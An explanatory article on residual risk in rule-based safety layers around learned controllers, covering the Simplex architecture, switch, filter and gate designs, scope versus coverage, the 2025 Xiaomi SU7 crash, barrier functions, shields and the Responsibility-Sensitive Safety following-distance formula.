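# Residual risk in partial rule-based safety layers around learned controllers

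## How a rule-based safety layer around a learned controller works

Many cars, drones, robots and industrial plants run under a learned controller, a component that engineers train from data and that chooses the actions of a physical or technical system. An example is the neural network that sets a self-driving car's speed and steering. Engineers usually add simpler software that follows written rules and can veto, correct or replace the actions the controller proposes. The safety layer is everything they add to stop unsafe actions. In a car, it may be a single emergency-braking program that can override the network. The layer makes harm rarer but does not rule it out, and the remaining risk depends a good deal on which dangers its designers anticipated.

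The reason for putting a rule-based layer around a learned controller is that people can check rules more thoroughly than they can check a large neural network. An engineer can read a one-line rule such as "keep enough distance to stop", test it at its limits and sometimes prove what follows from it, whereas tests of a large network only sample its behaviour. In *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022) give two reasons not to write the whole controller as rules. Rules cope badly with several goals at once, such as crossing an intersection safely, quickly and comfortably, and a handwritten rule book meant for every situation grows complicated and hides errors. Safety layers are handwritten too, so the second problem also applies to them, but a layer can avoid it by doing far less than the controller. For example, it can leave the driving to the network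 and look only for imminent collisions. This narrow scope keeps the layer simple enough to check, but it also makes the layer partial, because it covers only some of the ways the controller can fail.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version of the idea was originally designed for software upgrades, not machine learning. In the 1990s, a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute wanted to let factories and defence systems install new control software without shutting down. Many operators refused to change working code because an error could halt production. The standard protection, in which several computers vote on each output, did not help with upgrades. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, 1995) pointed out that an improved program on a minority of the computers has no effect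 because the others outvote it, while a faulty program on the majority brings the system down.

Their alternative, the Simplex architecture, lets the new program control the plant while a trusted controller is ready to take over. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum (a rod that tips over unless something keeps correcting it) and invited the audience to insert bugs into the running software. They reported that the control could get better but not worse. Three years later, *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a vapour-deposition system used to make semiconductors.

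Sha restated the idea in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. That description doesn't require the complex part to be new factory software, or even software. Sha (2008), *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, counts people among the components that nobody can verify. For example, a patient after surgery may press the button of a morphine pump at the wrong moments, and the pump as a whole must still be safe. A neural network can also serve as the unverified component.

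*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes the modern form, in which the complex controller may well contain deep neural networks. It is paired with a monitor and a backup controller. The monitor is the part of the safety layer that determines whether a state or a proposed action is unsafe. It could be, for instance, a program that compares the gap ahead of a car with the distance the car needs to stop. The backup controller is simpler than the learned one and takes over when the monitor detects an unsafe state or action. It can be crude, like the one used for a six-rotor drone in the experiments in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020), which cuts the thrust and opens a parachute.

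The monitor has to act before the system reaches a state from which the backup controller can't rescue it. The safe set is the set of states from which the safety layer can still prevent harm, if its assumptions hold. Maderbacher and colleagues call it the recoverable region. For a car behind a stopped lorry, it contains every combination of speed and distance from which full braking stops the car before it hits the lorry. A car travelling at motorway speed ten metres from the lorry has already left the safe set, and even a perfect monitor can no longer prevent the crash. In Sha's account, the Boeing 777 applies the same principle. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that a second, simpler controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, can keep stable.

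Formal safety guarantees hold only as far as their conditions are met. Sha's conditions are that faults in the unverified component do not corrupt the layer's own software, that the backup controller runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault the designers assumed possible. For example, an emergency-braking program that shares a processor with the neural network, and stalls whenever the network takes up too much processor time, fails the timing condition even if its braking rule is sound.

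### Switch, filter and gate

Safety layers commonly intervene in one of three ways: they switch to another controller, filter the action, or act as a gate that accepts or rejects a whole plan. All three can be compared in one example, where a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) towards a stopped car 100 metres ahead in its lane. The moving car's learned controller is a planner, which picks its path and speed for the next few seconds. The safety layer has a single rule, which sets a minimum gap to any vehicle ahead based on braking distance. At this speed the minimum is 45 metres, made up of about 33 metres to brake to a halt on a dry road, 10 metres travelled in the half second before the brakes take effect, and a 2-metre margin. The required gap shrinks as the car slows.

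With a switch, the planner drives until it is about to break the safety rule. Suppose it has misclassified the stopped car as a shadow and holds its speed. At a gap of 45 metres, the monitor hands control to the backup controller, which brakes as hard as the rule assumed and stops 2 metres short of the car. This is the original Simplex design. Aksjonov and Kyrki built such a switch for a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic. The learned and rule-based controllers compute their actions in parallel, and emergency-braking rules determine which action is sent to the car. Aksjonov and Kyrki also penalised the network during training whenever the rules intervened, so that it would learn to avoid triggering them. Some switches work in only one direction. In the drone design by Lazarus and colleagues, the backup controller stays in charge from when the parachute opens until the flight ends.

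A switch is easy to analyse because exactly one known controller is in command at any moment, but it is abrupt. A filter is gentler because it changes the proposed action only as much as safety requires. In the same scene, the filter leaves the planner's steering unchanged and caps the speed at the highest value the rule allows for the current gap, which is a little under 16 metres per second with 30 metres left. The car slows smoothly, and if the planner was going to brake in good time anyway, the filter changes nothing. Maderbacher and colleagues mention this family under the names "runtime enforcers" and "shields". The drawback is that the car may carry out a blend, such as the planner's steering at the filter's speed, that neither the planner's training nor the tests of a backup controller included.

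A gate checks each plan step by step before the car executes any of it. Suppose the planner has seen the stopped car and proposes to hold its speed for two seconds and then change lanes, which takes another two and a half. The gap would fall below 45 metres while the car was still in its lane, so the gate rejects the plan. The planner then proposes to change lanes at once. The car would be clear of the lane with 50 metres to spare, so the gate accepts. A gate catches problems earlier than a switch that watches only the current state, but it needs a fallback for when no acceptable plan arrives, usually a stored plan that ends in a stop.

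Sha illustrates the gate with a fast, unverified program that sorts a list. A small verified program prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items and checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, a slower verified program sorts the list instead. This check is complete because any list that passes is correctly sorted, whatever produced it. Driving has no such test, and Sha concedes that in control applications it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. He instead tests whether the system would still be within its stability margin after the command. The layer rejects a command that might leave the system outside that margin and accepts any other, without establishing that it is correct. This test makes safety layers practical, but it also admits commands that are wrong in ways the margin does not measure.

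These forms overlap. Sha's version of Simplex examines commands before execution, much as a gate does, and then switches controllers. All of them have a rule, a measurement to compare with it, and some power to act on the result.

### The vocabulary of what is left over

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, distinguishes between hazard, harm and risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In the scene above, the stopped car is the hazard, a passenger's broken rib is harm, and the risk depends on how likely such collisions are and how severe the harm is. The guide divides the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a dangerous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. A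 safety layer works almost entirely on the last of these, because it does not remove stopped cars from the road and, in most designs, does not improve the planner's ability to detect them.

The guide defines residual risk as the "risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented". An example is the chance that a car with a working emergency brake still hits a child who runs out from between parked vans, too close for the car to stop. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in an online electrical engineering vocabulary, distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user's further measures, so a figure means little unless it is clear whose measures are included.

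According to the ISO/IEC guide, some residual risk is unavoidable in every product. The guide defines "safe" as protected from recognized hazards, not from all hazards as people often assume, so a safe product can still carry dangers that nobody has listed. The guide also ranks protective devices, which include safety layers, below designs that remove the hazard, because even well-designed guards can fail or people can defeat them.

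Locating the leftover risk requires distinguishing a system's operational design domain from the scope of its safety layer. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and tasks for which engineers design the system. For a campus shuttle, it might be private roads in dry weather at speeds below 30 kilometres an hour. The scope of a safety layer is the set of hazards, states, objects, actions and operating modes that its rules address. The braking rule covers only vehicles ahead in the car's own lane while the car drives forward. If the shuttle has only that rule, cyclists who cross from side paths are outside the layer's scope, even though they are an everyday part of the shuttle's operational design domain.

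A demand is a situation in which the learned controller would cause harm if the safety layer did nothing, such as when the planner mistakes the stopped car for a shadow and holds its speed. Coverage is the probability that the layer prevents the harm when a demand occurs. A layer expected to prevent harm in 90 out of 100 demands has a coverage of 90 per cent. Coverage includes demands for which the layer has no rule, so it is a stricter measure than the rules' success rate in the cases they were written for.

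Layers can also err by acting. A false intervention is an action by the safety layer when no demand existed, such as an emergency stop for a steel plate lying flat on the road that the car could have driven over. The availability cost is the useful operation lost because the layer intervened. When a delivery drone opens its parachute over a field, that loss is the undelivered parcel and the hours until someone retrieves the aircraft. According to Lazarus and colleagues, a cautious layer switches to the backup too often and makes the system safe but inefficient, while a permissive one keeps the drone flying but sometimes lets it leave its permitted region. Maderbacher and colleagues attribute part of the loss to methods for verifying backup controllers, which tend to underestimate the safe set, so the layer takes over in states from which the backup could have recovered later. In practice,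 false interventions are hard to distinguish from necessary ones because nobody can observe what the planner would have done next if the layer had not braked.

In the scene with the gate, the planner's second plan, to change lanes at once, 50 metres short of the stopped car, passed. If a motorcycle is also coming up fast in the left lane, the gate lets the car move into its path, because the braking rule covers only the lane ahead and the gap there never falls below its limit. No part of the layer has malfunctioned. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can also change how a system responds, so that a Simplex design made for the intact system may no longer work. With worn brakes, for example, 45 metres is too short. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, want to apply the Simplex principle to telecommunication networks. There,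 several learned controllers act on shared equipment, and decisions that are acceptable one at a time can still clash. Even if a layer performs almost perfectly on the dangers its rules describe, it remains unclear how much risk is left when those rules address only part of what the controller does.

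## What a partial layer covers and what it leaves out

Scope and coverage are easy to confuse because both describe how much a safety layer handles. Engineers can determine the scope from the rules before the system runs, but coverage also depends on how well the sensors and brakes work and on which demands occur. A layer can have broad scope and low coverage, or the reverse.

A hypothetical delivery robot travels on pavements, and its safety layer has rules for pedestrians, cyclists, dogs, kerbs, potholes and opening car doors. Its only camera works poorly at dusk. Out of 100 demands, 95 involve something on that list, but the layer averts the harm in only 40 of them, so its coverage is 40 per cent despite its wide scope. A hypothetical warehouse truck has a single rule, which stops it when a laser scanner finds anything within two metres ahead. In this warehouse, 92 of 100 demands involve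 something straight ahead, and the truck stops in time in 90 of them, which gives this very narrow layer 90 per cent coverage.

Let *s* be the share of demands that fall within scope, *p* the layer's success rate on those demands, and *q* the share of the remaining demands in which it averts harm by luck, as when a robot brakes for a cyclist and so misses a pothole. Coverage is then *sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*. For the truck, *s* is 0.92, *p* is about 0.98 and *q* is zero, so coverage is about 0.90. When *q* is zero, coverage cannot exceed *s*, however good the sensors and brakes are.

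*s* can also change while the layer stays the same. Suppose the owner moves the truck to an outdoor yard, where lorries back into it from the side and loads slide off on the ramps. Perhaps only 40 of 100 demands now involve something straight ahead, and the truck prevents harm in about 39 of those, so its coverage has fallen by more than half.

### Five ways in which scope is partial

The widest gaps in a partial layer are whole types of hazard that it can't detect. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, divide the safety of robots that run on large pretrained networks into three types. Action safety means staying within physical limits, such as limits on collisions, joint angles and force. Decision safety means doing things that make sense in context, and human-centred safety means behaving in ways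 that people find predictable and can trust. A robot that sets a soft toy on a hot stove may respect every physical limit. Kim and colleagues argue that physical filters can't recognise such hazards, or tell when handing someone a knife is dangerous. Although this is a position paper, its argument is hard to dispute for a filter that receives only positions, speeds and forces, because these can be the same for a toy and a saucepan.

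The emergency brake of the Xiaomi SU7, a Chinese electric saloon car, illustrates the other four limits, some of which Xiaomi described publicly after a fatal crash in March 2025. *Xiaomi Auto Denies Claims 'Spontaneous Combustion' Caused Fire* (Zhang, 2025) reports the company's statement that the brake worked between 8 and 135 kilometres an hour, which is a limit on the region of states. The brake has no rule to apply at 140 kilometres an hour, or at walking pace in a car park, where a car can still injure a small child. The boundary can depend on several conditions at once. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, gives the upper limit as 135 kilometres an hour for a vehicle ahead but 120 for a stationary vehicle at night.

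Within those speeds, the brake responded only to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers. Xiaomi said that it did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones, water-filled barriers, rocks and animals, and that comparable systems in the industry worked the same way. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that the car's manual lists people lying on the ground among the things the collision warning may miss, so a pedestrian who falls over may no longer belong to a class the system handles. "May miss" suggests a weakness in sensing, whereas "does not respond" describes a limit set by the rules, but a driver who reads the manual has little reason to distinguish them.

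A layer may also recognise a danger but be unable to take the action needed to avoid it. The SU7's emergency brake could slow the car but not steer it. At motorway speed, a car often needs much less road to move one lane sideways than to stop, so steering can sometimes prevent a collision that braking would only make less severe. A brake-only layer cannot prevent such a collision even if its sensors have measured the obstacle perfectly.

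Finally, rules may apply in one operating mode but not in another. A car that brakes automatically when driving forward may not do so in reverse. Xiaomi did not add automatic braking in reverse until November 2025. A layer may also behave differently when the driver is steering than when the software is.

These limits add up because the layer covers a demand only if it falls within all of them. A forward-only brake does not respond to a cyclist crossing behind a reversing car, even though cyclists are a class of object it covers. If each of the five limits excludes a different 5 per cent of demands, the layer leaves out a quarter of them.

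### Partial, faulty and over-cautious layers

A partial layer has no rule for some demands. A faulty layer has a rule for a demand but fails to meet it because of a bug, a broken part or a wrong measurement. An over-cautious layer intervenes when it doesn't need to. The campus shuttle's layer is partial by design because its only rule is for braking. If its radar misses a stopped car in the shuttle's lane, the layer is also faulty.

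The labels matter because the remedies differ. A partial layer needs another rule, a faulty one needs repair, and an over-cautious one usually needs a narrower rule or a better sensor. But narrowing a rule also makes the layer more partial. TechNode, for example, links the SU7 brake's exclusion of cones and barriers to the risk of false braking. Roadworks may have hundreds of cones within a metre or two of passing traffic, and a brake that reacted to each one could repeatedly stop cars on a fast road.

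Unnecessary braking is also dangerous. Wenxuecity's *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025) describes how Kang Lin, a professional tester of assisted-driving systems, expected a car to misjudge a road sign and kept his foot ready over the accelerator. When the car braked hard, he pressed the pedal at once and avoided a possible collision from behind. An ordinary driver would probably not have been ready. Designers who exclude a class of objects may therefore be accepting one risk to reduce another, so the exclusion alone does not prove carelessness.

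The distinction between a fault and a limit is useful only if the manufacturer has written down the scope before an accident, in terms specific enough for someone else to check. Otherwise, the manufacturer can reclassify any fault as a limit by adding the missed object to a list of exclusions afterward. Even a clear exclusion written in advance does not show that the scope was wide enough for the roads the company sold the car for.

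### Hard cases

A laboratory robot might have a safety layer that limits its speed and grip so that it can't crush a hand. If its learned controller pours a flammable solvent beside a lit burner and the vapour catches fire, the robot can stay within those limits throughout. The layer has not malfunctioned, but it is partial because its rules don't cover fire. If engineers then add a rule to keep solvents a metre away from flames, the same fire could still break out because the camera mistakes the solvent for water. In that case the layer is faulty, because it has a rule for the hazard and the monitor failed to apply it. Classifying a failure therefore requires knowing which rules were in place as well as what happened.

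It is harder to decide whether a layer's scope covers harm from a sequence of permitted actions. Suppose a learned controller adds chlorine to a swimming pool and the safety layer rejects any dose above half a litre. The controller orders ten half-litre doses in an hour. Every dose passes, and the water injures the swimmers. If the engineers wrote the rule to catch single oversized doses, the accident is outside the layer's scope. If they wrote it to prevent overdosing, the accident is within the scope, and the layer is faulty by design because its rule doesn't limit the total dose.

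The engineers can repair the pool's layer by having the monitor keep a running total of the chlorine already in the water and check it as part of the state. This works because the harm builds up in a single quantity. A running total would not help with a robot that wedges open a fire door and later leaves a heater running in the corridor, since each action is harmless without the other and no total rises. With 100 permitted actions there are 9,900 ordered pairs of different actions and 970,200 ordered triples, far too many for anyone to write a rule for each. Belter and Głąbowski's telecommunication networks present a similar difficulty, except that the clashing actions come from different controllers.

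A car that avoids every collision can still do harm by blocking the road. Suppose it stops in a narrow street behind a parked van, and an ambulance cannot get past. The delay harms the patient's health, so it counts as harm under the ISO/IEC definition. An onlooker could not tell which of several causes made the car stop. If the planner failed to find a way past the van, the layer is partial because its rules cover collisions but not obstruction. If the layer stopped the car for a drifting plastic bag, it is over-cautious, and the result is much worse than a late passenger. The layer may also have correctly stopped the car for a pedestrian but had no rule for moving off again.

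A rule requiring the car to make way for sirens would help only if it is compatible with the existing rules. The car might have to mount the kerb or edge past a red light, and a collision rule with fixed margins could block both. Widening the scope can therefore create conflicts that the narrower layer did not have.

### The Xiaomi SU7 crash of 29 March 2025

Three university students died when their SU7 crashed on a motorway near Tongling, in Anhui province, at about 10:45 at night. The car was running Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), a level 2 system that steers, accelerates, brakes, changes lanes and follows slip roads while the driver has to pay constant attention. An industry insider told KrASIA that NOA perceives the road with a bird's-eye-view system and occupancy networks, which both use neural networks to build a picture of the surroundings. In this case, NOA was the learned controller,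 and the safety layer consisted of the obstacle warning, the emergency brake and the driver.

Nearly everything known about the last minutes before the crash comes from data that Xiaomi released, and the company had an interest in how people read them. The driver had switched on the assistance less than 20 minutes before the crash, according to Lew (2025), in *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash*, and the car had warned her that her hands were off the wheel. Road workers had closed part of the carriageway and diverted traffic into the opposite one. NOA was holding the car at 116 kilometres an hour. In the timeline that Wenxuecity reproduces, it warned of an obstacle at 22:44:24 and began to slow the car. The driver took over one second later. The car crashed between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, at about 97 kilometres an hour.

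KrASIA and others put the gap between warning and impact at about two seconds, though Xiaomi's timestamps allow up to four. *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), a Chinese newspaper article, places the warning about 64 metres before the obstacle. A car at 116 kilometres an hour covers that distance in two seconds, which fits the shorter estimate. Before the impact, the driver turned the wheel 22 degrees to the left and pressed the brake pedal to about 31 per cent, roughly half of what KrASIA describes as typical for hard braking. TechNode cites the American road safety regulator's figure of 2.3 seconds for an average response to an urgent alert, and Chinese government guidelines that suggest at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver's takeover.

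The emergency brake did not engage. Sources disagree about what the car hit. Zhang calls it a concrete post in one place and a guardrail in another, KrASIA calls it a concrete divider, and TechNode calls it a concrete guardrail. Insurance Journal's *China’s EV Automaker Xiaomi to Fix Assisted Driving Issue* (2025) calls it a cement pole at the side of the road. KrASIA adds that the car could have been warning about a concrete divider, cones or water-filled barriers, so it may have detected one thing and hit another. All of these objects are outside the brake's stated scope, which covers vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers. However, Xiaomi's list of exclusions clearly ruled out only the cones and water-filled barriers, and did not mention concrete by name.

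We cannot conclude that the gap in scope killed the students. Even with a rule for concrete, the emergency brake would have had only 64 metres to slow the car if it had detected the obstacle when NOA did. With the half-second delay and braking strength assumed in the earlier stopped-car example, it would have reduced the speed to about 77 kilometres an hour at impact. One of KrASIA's experts was more optimistic and thought an emergency brake could slow the car to 30 or 40 kilometres an hour if it detected something within 100 metres. Either speed would have made the impact much less violent. A battery specialist told KrASIA that most packs have thermal protection for crashes up to 80 kilometres an hour, so a slower impact might also have prevented the fire, but the published data are not enough to establish this.

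Other factors contributed or may have contributed. Zhu Xichan, a professor of automotive safety at Tongji University, told the Chinese newspaper that the warning came too late and that the driver did not brake fully. He also thought a car should withdraw NOA from a driver who stays distracted after more than two reminders. Such a rule would address driver inattention, a hazard that no list of obstacles includes. The car had no lidar, a laser sensor that is better than cameras at detecting distant stationary objects. Relatives said the doors would not open after the crash. Xiaomi replied in April 2025 that it had not had access to the car and could not tell.

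The driver's role shows why scope alone is a poor guide to protection. Under level 2 rules she was responsible for every hazard on the road, including the concrete, so the human part of the layer had the widest possible scope. But she had about two seconds to look up, understand the scene and act, which gave her little chance of preventing the crash. The emergency brake could react far faster but had no rule for the concrete. In theory, each part made up for the other's weakness. 南方都市报's *小米SU7事故后* (2025) reports that Chinese regulations did not settle who is responsible when a system asks the driver to take over and the driver does not respond in time.

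### Investigations, recalls and a wider scope

Tongling's authorities set up a special investigation team, the Chinese news site Jiemian reported, but as of October 2026 they do not appear to have published a finding on the cause. There is an official report on another crash, in which three people died in a Changan car under assisted driving at Ruijin in October 2025. According to Global Times' *Fatal expressway crash involving assisted-driving system sparks debate over driver responsibility*, the investigators named as causes both the distracted driver and a broken-down lorry that stood in the lane without proper warning signs. They also faulted the lorry's operator for running an unsafe vehicle. A report on the Tongling crash might well name several causes too.

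In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 standard SU7s, the version that crashed at Tongling. The recall covered nearly a third of all SU7s delivered (Wu, 2025, *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*), and Xiaomi fixed the problem with an over-the-air software update. According to Jiemian's *Xiaomi recalls 116,887 SU7 EVs over highway assist safety risk*, the stated defect was that some cars with the highway pilot on might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle rare extreme situations, which raised the risk of a collision if the driver did not step in.

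This wording shows that a regulator can treat poor handling of rare situations as a defect, even when the manufacturer has told drivers to stay alert. It concerns the highway pilot and its warnings, not the list of objects that trigger the emergency brake, and it is not a verdict on the Tongling crash. Two days earlier, China had published draft safety rules for level 2 cars, intended to take effect in 2027.

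At the Guangzhou motor show in November 2025, Xiaomi announced that its emergency brake would work from 1 to 135 kilometres an hour going forward and from 1 to 30 in reverse, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi stresses safety-first philosophy as it unveils upgraded driver-assistance tech* (2025). Gasgoo gives the previous lower limit as 5 kilometres an hour, but Xiaomi had given it as 8 in April. 42HOW's *Is Xiaomi's Enhanced Safety Driving System a Game Changer?* adds that the brake became better at recognising stationary obstacles such as walls and poles. Xiaomi also introduced emergency steering for speeds between 80 and 135 kilometres an hour. It swerves up to twice in a row when full braking would still end in a severe collision and there is room to move aside.

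The update widened the scope in four of the five ways described above: speed, class of object, channel of action and operating mode. The type of hazard stayed the same, since every new function is still meant to prevent or soften collisions. According to 42HOW, the new steering function relies partly on lidar. The car at Tongling had no lidar, so owners of cars like it can't assume that all of the wider scope applies to them.

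Regulators also began drafting rules for door handles after the Tongling crash, according to Bloomberg's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025). In 2026, China banned concealed handles on electric cars. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in August several manufacturers announced a large recall over door handles, which included 390,435 SU7s. According to Euronext, regulators were concerned that people might struggle to find or use the emergency releases after a crash. Such changes can save lives that no braking rule would, because they limit the harm after the safety layer has failed to prevent a collision.

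A later accident is hard to classify. In June 2026, a 2024 base-model SU7 with lane centring switched on came out of a bend and drove into a large mound of earth without slowing down. The road was not yet open to traffic, though the driver, who was unhurt, said she had seen no signs warning of this. 24 Канал's *Xiaomi SU7 перелетів через земляний насип через збій системи безпеки* attributes the accident in its headline to a failure of the safety system, and cites experts who think a lidar would probably have detected the mound. Under the scope Xiaomi described in April 2025, the brake had no rule for a heap of earth, so the layer was partial and had not failed in the strict sense. If the car had received the later update, and if a mound counts as a stationary obstacle like a wall, the accident would point to a fault.

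## What a proof of safety assumes

Some safety layers come with a mathematical proof. Every such proof shows only that the system stays in the safe set if it starts there and the proof's assumptions hold. The proof can rule out errors in the rule itself, but it doesn't settle how much risk remains inside the layer's scope.

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, write this guarantee in one line:

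`init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe`

Here *init* describes the starting states, *ctrl* the actions that the safety layer permits, and *plant* the physics, usually as differential equations. The star means that the cycle of choosing an action and letting the physics run can repeat any number of times. The square brackets mean that *safe* is true in every state the cycle can reach. The learned controller does not appear in the formula. The proof covers every choice among the permitted actions, so nobody has to understand why a neural network chose a particular action.

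The proof holds only if *ctrl* and *plant* match the real machine. Hunt and colleagues explicitly assume that the object detector locates every object to within a known error, that the system starts safe and always has at least one safe action left, and that the models of the physics and the controller are correct. They call these assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems to satisfy".

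If the proof is sound, the probability of ever leaving the safe set can't exceed the probability that the system started outside it or that at least one assumption failed. Engineers have to estimate this second probability from measurements of brakes, roads and drivers, because it can't be derived mathematically.

### Barrier functions and shields

For continuous motion, engineers often define the safe set with a control barrier function. This function gives every state x a number h(x), which works as a margin, and the safe set contains the states where h(x) ≥ 0. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, require h to be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one. Inside the safe set, the layer permits only actions that satisfy

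dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a function that equals zero at zero and increases with h. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as less of it remains, and at h = 0 it may not shrink at all. If α(h) is kh for some constant k, the margin never falls below h(0)e^(−kt), a curve that gets ever closer to zero without reaching it.

In the earlier example, a car approaches a stopped car at 20 metres per second. Ignoring the reaction delay, let d be the gap, v the speed, a the acceleration and b the strongest braking, here 6 m/s². A natural margin is the gap minus the braking distance, h = d − v²/(2b). The gap shrinks at the rate v and the braking distance changes at the rate va/b, so dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b). With α(h) = 0.5h, the layer lets the planner accelerate at up to 4 m/s² when the gap is 100 metres. At 50 metres and the same speed, it requires braking of at least 3.5 m/s². At about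 33 metres, the edge of the safe set, it permits only full braking at 6 m/s². If worn brakes can deliver only 5 m/s², no available action satisfies the inequality there, and the proof no longer applies to the car.

Shields do the same job for systems that move in steps. Suppose a delivery robot uses one or two units of battery per street block, depending on the wind, and must never run flat away from its charger. A state is winnable if the robot can reach the charger whatever the wind does, which requires at least two units for each block of distance. The robot is three blocks out with nine units left. If it goes one block further, it will have seven or eight units and need eight. The state with seven units is not winnable, so the shield blocks the move, even though the robot would probably reach the charger. If it turns back, it will have seven or eight units and need only four, so the shield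 permits the move.

Let W be the largest set of safe states from which some action always keeps the system in W, whatever the environment does. A computer can find W by deleting the unsafe states, then deleting every state from which every action could lead to a deleted state, and repeating until nothing changes. The shield permits an action only if every possible successor state is in W. The word "winnable" comes from treating the environment as an opponent who always picks the worst successor. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield gives the learning agent a list of safe actions at each step. The guarantee holds whichever listed action the agent chooses, even while it is learning.

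The proof depends on which successors the engineers counted as "possible". Suppose the robot is four blocks from home with eight units, which is winnable, but an unusual gust means it uses three units on the first block back. It now has five units for three blocks and may need six. The shield applied its rule correctly, but the engineers' list of successors did not include the state that gust led to.

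### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed by researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, applies this kind of proof to ordinary traffic. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out to prove that a car never causes an accident, provided that other road users stay within reasonable limits. They don't try to prove absolute safety, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot ensure that none of them hits it. A car that follows RSS perfectly can therefore still be in crashes that are someone else's fault, and those crashes are part of its residual risk.

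The first of their five rules is not to hit anyone from behind. The minimum gap follows from a single worst case. The leader, travelling at v_f, brakes as hard as it can, at b_f, and stops after v_f²/(2b_f). The follower, travelling at v_r, takes a reaction time ρ before it brakes, and in the worst case it accelerates at a throughout that time. It covers v_rρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then brakes at b_r, the weakest braking that the rule allows for, and covers another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r). The starting gap has to be at least the difference between the two stopping distances:

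d_min = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and the follower takes 0.5 seconds to react, accelerating at 3 m/s² during that time. It then brakes at 4 m/s². The follower covers 12.9 metres while reacting and 87.8 metres while braking from 26.5 m/s. The leader brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 39.1 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 61.6 metres.

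An inductive argument uses this distance to show that the car does not hit the leader at any point in the drive. The car starts parked and has not collided with anything. Once it moves, it is in no danger of hitting the leader until the gap shrinks to d_min. From then on it must accelerate no harder than the formula assumes during the reaction time, and then brake at least as hard as the formula assumes, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The definition of d_min rules out a collision in that period, and the same reasoning applies each time the gap shrinks to d_min again.

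With several vehicles nearby, the car calculates an acceleration limit for each one and obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this works because each rule only sets a maximum acceleration. A rule that required the car to speed up when another approached fast from behind could conflict with the need to brake for the car ahead.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) rebuilt the lengthwise part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about physical systems, and proved the absence of collisions. Koopman, Osyk and Weast had earlier found a flaw in the original formula, described in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). The formula compares only where the two cars stop, but a follower with much better brakes can hit the leader partway through the manoeuvre and still have a calculated stopping point behind it. If the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the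 leader at 4, with the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, yet the follower gains 2.4 metres on the leader before their speeds match. The original proof assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the leader, but the statement it is meant to prove omits this condition. Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded when it owned Mobileye, added a second formula for such cases.

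### When an assumption is wrong

Even a repaired formula depends on accurate inputs. Suppose the follower's brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 4. It then needs a gap of 90.9 metres. If it keeps only the 61.6 metres the rule requires, it hits the stopped leader at about 13 m/s, or 48 kilometres an hour. The impact speed is 26.5 m/s times the square root of the missing share of braking, so losing a quarter of the braking leaves half the speed at impact. Even a 10 per cent shortfall leads to an impact at more than 8 m/s.

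The table below shows the same calculation for other wrong assumptions, one at a time. In each row, the follower kept the 61.6 metres the rule required.

| What differs from the assumption | Gap needed (m) | Impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Follower brakes at 3 m/s², not 4 | 90.9 | 13.3 |
| Reaction takes 1 second, not 0.5 | 85.4 | 13.8 |
| Leader brakes at 10 m/s², not 8 | 69.4 | 7.9 |
| Leader stops dead against an obstacle | 100.7 | 17.7 |
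| Road slopes down by 5 per cent | 71.3 | 8.3 |

Koopman and colleagues describe how such errors come about. Overheating, worn tyres or a splash from a puddle can weaken braking. The leader may have better tyres than its manufacturer fitted, or it may hit a fallen boulder and stop faster than any brake could stop it. The road can also change partway through a stop. They give the example of a lorry that spilled its load of slime eels across the road. In snow, the leader may brake on a cleared tyre track while the follower, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

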